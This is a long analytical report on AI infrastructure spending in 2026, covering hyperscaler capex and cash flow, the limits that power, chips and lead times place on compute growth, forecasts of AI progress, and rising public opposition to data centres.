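| Third quarter of 2026 | Capex, $ billions | Free cash flow, $ billions | Cut needed |
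|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 44% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | None |

Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with +$14.8 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Amazon would have needed to cut its capex by about 20% over those twelve months to bring free cash flow to zero, so the figure for the single quarter makes its position look worse than it was.

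Meta reported first, on 21 October. It raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion, and its shares fell 6.1% the next day. The price of insuring its debt against default reached a new high. A portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

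A week later, Alphabet had the worst day in its history. Its shares fell almost 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) dates the four companies' loss of about $900 billion to a single Thursday, but that figure is better understood as the total for the reporting season, because Meta's shares had fallen a week earlier and Microsoft's had initially risen after its results.

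Capex was only part of the reason. Google's search revenue grew by 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter, and investors feared that AI answers were replacing the search pages where it sells advertisements. Amazon's retail business was also weak. Both companies' cloud divisions did very well, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Investors seem to have worried most about companies whose older businesses, which pay for AI, were slowing. A war in Iran and rising oil prices had already made investors nervous.

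Microsoft escaped the initial sell-off because revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48% and the company still had cash left after capital spending. But it leaves some construction to neoclouds, which borrow to pay for it. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) lists contracts worth $9.7 billion with IREN and $17.4 billion with Nebius. Late deliveries from these partners also kept Microsoft's spending below analysts' forecasts. Its cash flow is therefore strong partly because other companies took on debt and delivered late.

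A company loses no cash when its market value falls, but it must sell more of itself to raise the same amount from new shares. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of new shares. That would have been 2.2% of the company at its value before the results, about $3.85 trillion, and was 2.5% after the fall. The difference is too small to force Alphabet to change its plans. TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending. Meta's shares had fallen much further before Zuckerberg cut its spending in 2022.

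### What followed in November

The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 6.4% on 5 November. In Bank of America's survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, PYMNTS reported. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase their capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. These answers measure investors' mood well, but they are weak evidence that spending will collapse, since even a cut of a few per cent would count.

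No hyperscaler appears to have cut its 2027 spending plans by the third week of November. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that in mid-October, before the sell-off, the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 capital spending by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to more than $1.5 trillion. That would be 60% more than in 2026.

Chip orders also remained strong. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts had expected, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. But that quarter has an extra week, so the forecast implies only about 4% more revenue per week. Nvidia often beats its forecasts, though, and had expected only $108 billion for the quarter just reported. Its new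 forecast ends in January, so it gives little information about the rest of 2027.

Two days later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial sale according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Strong demand let it sell more shares than planned at $83 each, above its range of $70–78, and the shares closed 17% higher. But investors had become more cautious in the preceding weeks. In early October some had thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion, but after the market fell on 5 November the valuations under discussion were $1.2–1.3 trillion. Index funds may also buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, whatever their managers think of AI.

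Slower growth at Anthropic had contributed to the October worries, but The Business Times made the slowdown look much worse than it was. It reported that third-quarter revenue had risen about 45% "from a year ago", when the increase was over the previous quarter. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter and over three times its revenue for all of 2025. Growth was still slower than in the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled from the first.

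The November share sale is evidence that investors would still invest in frontier AI after a sharp fall in the market. They were less willing to reward established companies for building more data centres, even though Anthropic will spend much of its money on the same kind of equipment.

### Why stopping is hard, and why it could be sudden

Signed contracts make it harder to cut spending quickly. Meta, for example, can't decline to renew its Hyperion lease until 2033, and it would still owe money under its guarantee if it left. But contracts protect only the spending they cover. If a company with a $200 billion budget has committed $80 billion and has to cut $60 billion, its total spending falls by 30%, but its uncommitted spending falls by half. New chip orders and experiments could therefore shrink much faster than the total.

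Some commitments are also weaker than they look. Microsoft reduced its agreement with the neocloud Nscale in October because of delays in getting electricity. ServerNews reports that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could slip into 2027 or later. If other contracts let customers leave when a supplier is late, hyperscalers that wanted to spend less would have many chances to do so.

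Competition keeps companies spending, because one that stops alone could lose customers to the others. But the first significant cut by a large company could lead its rivals to cut too, since they would risk less by cutting after a rival had, and managers with private doubts would have an excuse to act on them.

Lenders could also cut their lending at the same time. Liberty Street Economics warns that the same insurers, asset managers and pension funds own AI companies' bonds, loans backed by data-centre rents, and private debt. If one of these investments lost value, these investors might lend less in all three markets. Oracle and the neoclouds would suffer first, because they depend most on new borrowing.

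Even so, a loss of outside finance would probably not halve AI spending by itself. In their most recent quarter, the five hyperscalers' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion, according to PYMNTS. If nobody would lend to them or buy their shares, they would have to cut capex by about 14%, or somewhat more if they also kept paying dividends and repaying old debts. That would end the growth planned for 2027 but leave spending far above its 2025 level.

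The weaker companies are also too small to halve spending on their own. If Oracle and SpaceX stopped investing completely, the combined 2026 capex of those two and the four largest spenders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) would fall by about 17%. For it to halve, the four would also have to cut theirs by about 40%. To cut that much, their boards and founders would need a stronger reason than expensive credit, such as falling revenue from AI customers or from the older businesses that pay for most of the build-out.

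## How long can spending keep growing, and what happens to AI progress if it stops?

AI spending can't keep growing at its present rate for decades, because it would soon exceed US GDP. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capital spending will rise by 44% in 2027, to $1.09 trillion, when US GDP will be about $32.4 trillion. The table extends these figures, with GDP growing by 3% a year.

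| Yearly growth in capex after 2027 | 2028, $ billions | 2029 | 2030 | Share of US GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 2,180 | 4,360 | 8,720 | 25% |
| 44% | 1,574 | 2,272 | 3,280 | 9% |
| 3%, in line with GDP | 1,123 | 1,156 | 1,191 | 3.4% |

The five companies' capex is forecast to almost double in 2026. If it kept doubling each year, they would spend more in 2030 than the $5.7 trillion expected for all US private fixed investment in 2027. Growth of 44% a year is easier to imagine, and would bring capex in 2030 to about the share of GDP that British railway investment briefly reached in 1847. Analysts estimate that AI companies need two to four dollars of revenue for each dollar of spending, so capex at that level would require roughly $7–13 trillion of revenue. If capex kept growing at 44% a year, it would equal US GDP by about 2037.

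World GDP is about three and a half times US GDP, so comparing capex with world GDP instead would postpone that point by less than four years. Faster economic growth would not delay it much either. If US GDP grew by 10% a year after 2027, capex growing at 44% would still reach almost 8% of GDP in 2030.

### Compute can grow when spending does not

If spending levelled off, companies would still buy more compute each year because newer chips do more work per dollar. Suppose a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. Companies that double their spending in a year then buy 2.6 times as much compute. This is close to the recent trend, as Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. With flat spending, that growth would slow from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year.

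Even if spending fell by half, the world's stock of AI compute would not shrink immediately. Companies would buy about two-thirds as much new compute as in the year before, but few existing chips would need replacing because most are recent. If chips last five years, the stock would still grow by almost 40% that year, instead of 150%. An AI winter could therefore begin while researchers had more compute than ever.

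Developers of frontier AI can also delay a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. But even if the five leading developers took all of it, instead of about 38%, they would have only 2.6 times as much, or about one year of growth at the recent rate. They have already begun to grow faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling.

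Another source of growth in training compute, longer training runs, may soon run out. Developers have made runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. But a developer that trains one model for too long misses better chips and methods that appear during the run. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

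### Power, chips and memory

Physical shortages could slow AI progress before investors cut spending. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by the end of the decade. The table gives the results as multiples of the compute that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, relative to GPT-4 |
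|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 500–15,000 times |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 1,000–100,000 times |
| AI chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s for training | 5,000–250,000 times |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | 3,000–10 million times |
| Delays between steps of the computation | – | 150,000–5 million times |

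Epoch AI concluded that a training run with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. The largest run in Epoch AI's later records, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, they would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2029.

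The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. The difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one place, or connecting distant data centres well enough to train one model across them.

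A year later, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined more than 500 systems. It projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Construction has since gone somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now have roughly 1 GW, and at that rate the record would pass 9 GW in 2029. But two years of records from a few sites are weak evidence about projects nine times as large, and local opposition could stop some of them.

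In 2024, Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip supply besides the factories that make processors: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processors quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

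Ordinary computer memory has become scarce too. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson reports that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects shortages to ease when new factories open in 2028. The source is a personal blog, so the 2028 date deserves little weight. Because memory prices have risen, some of the growth in capex may reflect more expensive parts rather than more compute.

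These shortages do not mean that spending is about to fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. As long as customers are waiting, companies have a reason to keep building, even if the shortages make them build more slowly than they would like.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Larger projects also take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a developer can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months, but needs two or three years for a very large data centre or power plant. A $300 billion project would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

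OpenAI had roughly $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030. Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035 because it expects investors to fund expansion in stages and wait to see what each stage earns, with the delays adding up.

Investors have been less cautious than this so far. OpenAI's spending on compute is now tripling every year, and the hyperscalers committed to roughly doubling their capex in 2026 before they knew what the 2025 equipment would earn. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Construction time is a firmer limit than investors' caution. SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but chip factories take longer to build.

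### How forecasts of advanced AI treat spending

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made spending an explicit part of forecasting AI. Cotra tried to forecast when someone would train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute this might take by comparing AI models with the human brain and evolution, then calculated when a developer could afford it.

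Cotra's calculation combined cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and she moved it to about 2040 in 2022.

Cotra's limit applies to a single training run, so the industry's total capital spending has not broken it. One per cent of US GDP was about $315 billion in 2026. That autumn, Anthropic was spending only about $40 billion a year on all its compute and infrastructure.

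Several writers have since argued that the chance of transformative AI in any given year will fall after about 2030, if it has not arrived by then. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out that much of the recent growth in compute came from changes that can happen only once. A company can go from spending millions of dollars on AI to spending hundreds of billions, but it can't repeat an increase of that size. It also gains only once from replacing general-purpose chips with chips designed for AI.

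Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, made a similar case in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He expected growth in compute and the number of AI researchers to become hard to sustain around 2030, so AI would either become transformative by about then or start to improve more slowly.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason progress might slow earlier. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. Developers made large gains by expanding this training from a small base, which at first added little to their total costs. Once it takes up a large part of the training budget, another tenfold increase requires a much larger total budget.

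*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Scaling that took about six years would then take 20–25 years to repeat.

If spending stopped growing, the yearly chance of transformative AI would fall by an amount that depends mainly on whether algorithms kept improving. The table shows how much difference this makes, using an illustrative 5% chance that each tenfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) is enough for transformative AI.

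| | Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 6% |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve as before | 1.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 3% |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow down equally | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1% |

A 3% yearly chance of transformative AI adds up to about 46% over twenty years, while a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 18%. Someone can therefore expect growth in compute to slow and still think transformative AI is fairly likely in the 2030s or 2040s.

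### A study of AI progress under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. They forecast the time horizon of AI models. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model has a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

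The forecast uses two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. In the second, how fast algorithms improve depends on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments. The parameter λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

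If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, and F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Everything multiplying g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

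Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. The relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a power law with γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off slightly in the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

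Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose progress drops to a third of its former speed in 2028. A milestone expected in 2029 would arrive in 2031, two years late, and one expected in 2031 would arrive in 2037, six years late.

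They also tested two of their assumptions. The main model treats compute as the only limit on research. When they included human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed that each increase in compute brings smaller gains than the last, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

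The data alone can't show that slower compute growth would cause slower progress. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that do so will appear proportional. Researchers, data and revenue also grew. The causal claim comes from the second equation, in which experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. The dates depend on a trend measured up to 2025 and on plans that OpenAI can change, so they are less reliable than the general finding that a slowdown would delay the hardest milestones most.

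### Could AI keep improving on a flat budget?

In its paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in algorithms. There is good evidence that algorithms and computer systems are becoming more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A developer with a fixed budget could use these efficiency gains to run more experiments.

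But researchers made all these gains while their compute was growing quickly. Some discoveries may need larger experiments than a flat budget would allow, and methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. The recent rate of algorithmic progress is therefore probably an upper estimate of what human researchers would achieve if compute grew more slowly.

AI itself might do much of the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not prevent AI systems from improving algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware, but it describes itself as a rough research note. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* disagrees, because AI systems doing research would still need compute for experiments and data from the real world.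 They would also run on the same chips as their experiments.

If compute had been growing three- or fourfold a year and that growth rate halved, the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers implies that the effective number of researchers would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep progress at its old speed. No company could hire people that quickly, but the number of AI systems doing research might grow that fast. The calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute, which they can't do if experiments need a fixed amount of it.

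OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of their coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month. This figure measures how much AI work they request, not how much faster they make discoveries. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress before 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

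### GATE and the case for spending far more

Some economic modelling implies that the world should already be spending far more on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI could automate work and change economic growth. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then perform more tasks, the economy grows, and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

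*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE, with its default settings, puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 65 times what the five hyperscalers spent on capex that year. The number is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even one year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

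The result depends on several strong assumptions:

- Every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation, and AI can replace workers without robots or other new equipment.
- A single planner chooses investment to maximise everyone's consumption over time. Real companies care about the part of the gains they can keep, and they compete with one another.
- Training data never run out.
- Expanding compute quickly becomes more expensive, but the model does not separately represent power supplies, chip factories or the years needed to build them.

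The assumption of a single planner matters most for forecasting spending. In a review that Epoch AI published with the model, the economist Ben Golub noted that the planner's choice was not meant to represent what a market would do. The $25 trillion figure is therefore an estimate of how much spending would be best for the world under GATE's assumptions, not a prediction of what companies will spend.

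Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. Allowing for companies that capture only part of the benefits of their research barely changed the model's investment figure for 2025. Adding uncertainty about how much work AI could automate reduced it to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. But in this version they set the chance that full automation is possible at 50%. An investor who thought the chance was 2% would have far less reason to spend that much.

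GATE's short-term predictions are also unrealistic. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. But the technical paper for *GATE* explains that the model leaves out AI's effects on other technologies, and those effects could make investment more valuable.

Potlogea and Ho still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. The result does little to help companies pay for more data centres, because the workers and customers who might benefit from full automation in the 2040s can't pay for chips in 2027.

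## Will the public and governments go on accepting it?

AI companies do not need public approval to keep spending. No legislature votes on Amazon's capital expenditure, as Congress had to each year on money for the Superconducting Super Collider. Even Apollo kept its funding when few Americans thought it was worth the cost. But companies need permission to build data centres, and Americans have become much less willing to give it.

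### Where companies need consent

The public and its representatives can affect construction in several ways:

- Local governments decide through zoning and building permits whether a data centre can go on a particular site.
- Grid operators and utilities decide when it can connect to the electricity network.
- State regulators decide how much of the cost of new power lines falls on data centres and how much on households.
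- Legislatures grant tax breaks, and can also restrict or ban construction.

A data centre earns nothing if it is refused a permit or a grid connection, so a refusal matters far more to its owner than a higher electricity price. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $530 million, so a 50% price rise would add about $260 million a year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such a campus costs about $41 billion. Assuming a five-year chip life and a 10% return, its owner needs a surplus of roughly $8.8 billion a year to recover that cost, and the price rise would equal about 3% of that surplus.

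Many people would accept data centres on certain conditions. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested political messages for progressive campaigners. A message about building more data centres while making technology companies pay their fair share had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for one about slowing or stopping construction. In July 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52–0, with support from both parties, for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require regulators to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). If conditions like these were enough to satisfy the public, companies could gain its acceptance at little cost.

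### What Americans think of AI and of data centres

Americans were wary of AI before they paid much attention to data centres. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In an AP-NORC poll that September, about four in ten adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

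Opinion of AI in general has changed little since then, but opinion of data centres has become much worse. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference too small to be meaningful. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

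Other pollsters found even more opposition: Gallup in March (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), Heatmap Pro and Embold Research in August (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026), and Decision Desk (TechRadar, *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, 2026).

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people were asked about | Opposed |
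|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | AI data centres in their area | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | New data centres in their area, with a neutral answer offered | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | The same | 61% |
| Decision Desk | Not given | AI data centres near their homes | 69% |
| Heatmap Pro and Embold Research | August | A data centre near where they live | 75% |

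The wording of the question makes a large difference. Gallup and Annenberg both polled in March, and their results differed by 22 points. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed data centres, as a quarter did in the summer, and Gallup mentioned AI in its question. The best evidence of a trend is therefore the 12-point rise between Annenberg's surveys, which used the same question.

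Pew surveyed Americans twice about particular effects of data centers. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the answers of 8,512 adults in January, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports those of 10,548 adults in July and August.

| Share who think data centres are mostly bad for | January | July–August |
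|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Public attention and disapproval seem to have grown together. In January, a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centres. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centres were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centres may read more about them, so this does not prove that attention causes disapproval. Many opinions also rest on little knowledge. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found in June that few people claimed to know a lot about the subject.

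Using AI does not seem to make people more tolerant of data centres. Annenberg found that 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 60% of the frequent users opposed a data centre in their area, almost the same as the 64% of non-users.

Useful early results helped earlier public programmes keep their funding, but they may help data centres less, because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, while the noise and traffic affect only the neighbours. The Super Collider had the opposite problem, because the whole country paid for it and the benefits were local.

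Even so, data centres are less popular than nuclear power stations. When Gallup asked a similarly worded question about building a nuclear plant nearby, 53% opposed it. Opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

### Countries where opinion is warmer

People in much of Asia are far more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its samples in several developing countries were more urban and educated than the population, so the true gap is probably smaller.

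People who aren't worried about AI may still oppose a data centre next door. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, South Koreans were the least worried about AI, with 16% saying they were more concerned than excited. But by mid-August 2026, residents of one Seoul district had been protesting against a data centre for 172 days, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. In July, South Korean officials announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

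European governments are also adding restrictions. The News International reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites and that Denmark has passed a law that could put data centres last in the queue for electricity. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that opposition has delayed or cancelled $42 billion of investment in Europe. American companies that meet resistance at home could build some data centres abroad, but Europe may not be an easy alternative.

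### How much construction opponents have stopped

Several organisations count the American data centre projects affected by local opposition, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines blocked and delayed projects. Fortune (2026) gives the corresponding figure for 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, using public records and financial information. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a third count, by Relae.

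| Counter | Period | Projects | Planned investment | Includes delays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Yes |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | – | $260 billion | No |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | – | $130 billion | No |
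| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | No |

Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, even though both exclude delays. Heatmap considers its figures an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro sell research on local opposition, so they have a commercial interest in making it look important. Their counts may still be right, but it matters what they include. Jefferson Public Radio reports that towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction in early 2026, but that figure, from Data Center Watch, includes projects that were only delayed.

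Data center cancellations have clearly risen. Heatmap Pro counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

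Local opponents can stop a project very quickly. In February, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to end a small project less than two weeks after it became public. But a vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents had voted against it.

These losses are still small compared with the industry's plans. Industrial Info Resources, which sells market data, counted 3,146 American data-centre projects planned to start between 2026 and 2030, worth about $3 trillion. It found 353 others, worth about $205 billion, that developers had cancelled or put on hold. Random Lengths News cites Heatmap's estimate that another $1 trillion of investment faces serious local opposition, and that about half of the projects that met such opposition this year were cancelled.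 If opponents stopped half of that $1 trillion, the loss would be about $500 billion, or one-sixth of the $3 trillion.

That estimate probably exaggerates the effect on total spending, because a company that loses one site can often build on another. Developers may also propose more projects than they expect to complete, and some cancelled projects would have failed even without protests. The $260 billion is also not directly comparable to the hyperscalers' yearly capital spending, because a large project's budget covers several years.

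More than 300 cities, towns and counties had restricted or suspended data-centre construction by October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that these measures had delayed only three projects, with 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. It gives no source for the count of three projects, and Relae found that zoning bans had stopped four in a single quarter. But it is plausible that most bans have stopped nothing yet, because governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

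Such restrictions could matter more later, as companies run out of places that will accept data centres. In July, New York's governor suspended state permits for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

### The Texas pause

Texas also paused some data centres, although its government had long encouraged the industry. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas power grid, to audit data centres waiting to connect. The agencies could not approve any more of these connections until they finished the audit.

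National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the order covers data centres of every type and size in ERCOT's queue. Developers must disclose who owns each project, what public subsidies it receives, how much power and water it will use, and how they will limit noise and traffic. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power the grid could supply to new users of 75 megawatts or more.

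The order does not ban construction. It does not cover the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, and data centres that generate all their own power may also be exempt. Headlines made the pause look larger than it was. The figure in Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* covers everything in the queue, about a tenth of which is not data centres. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* that no more than 300 projects face an audit, and that ERCOT had already planned to audit some of them.

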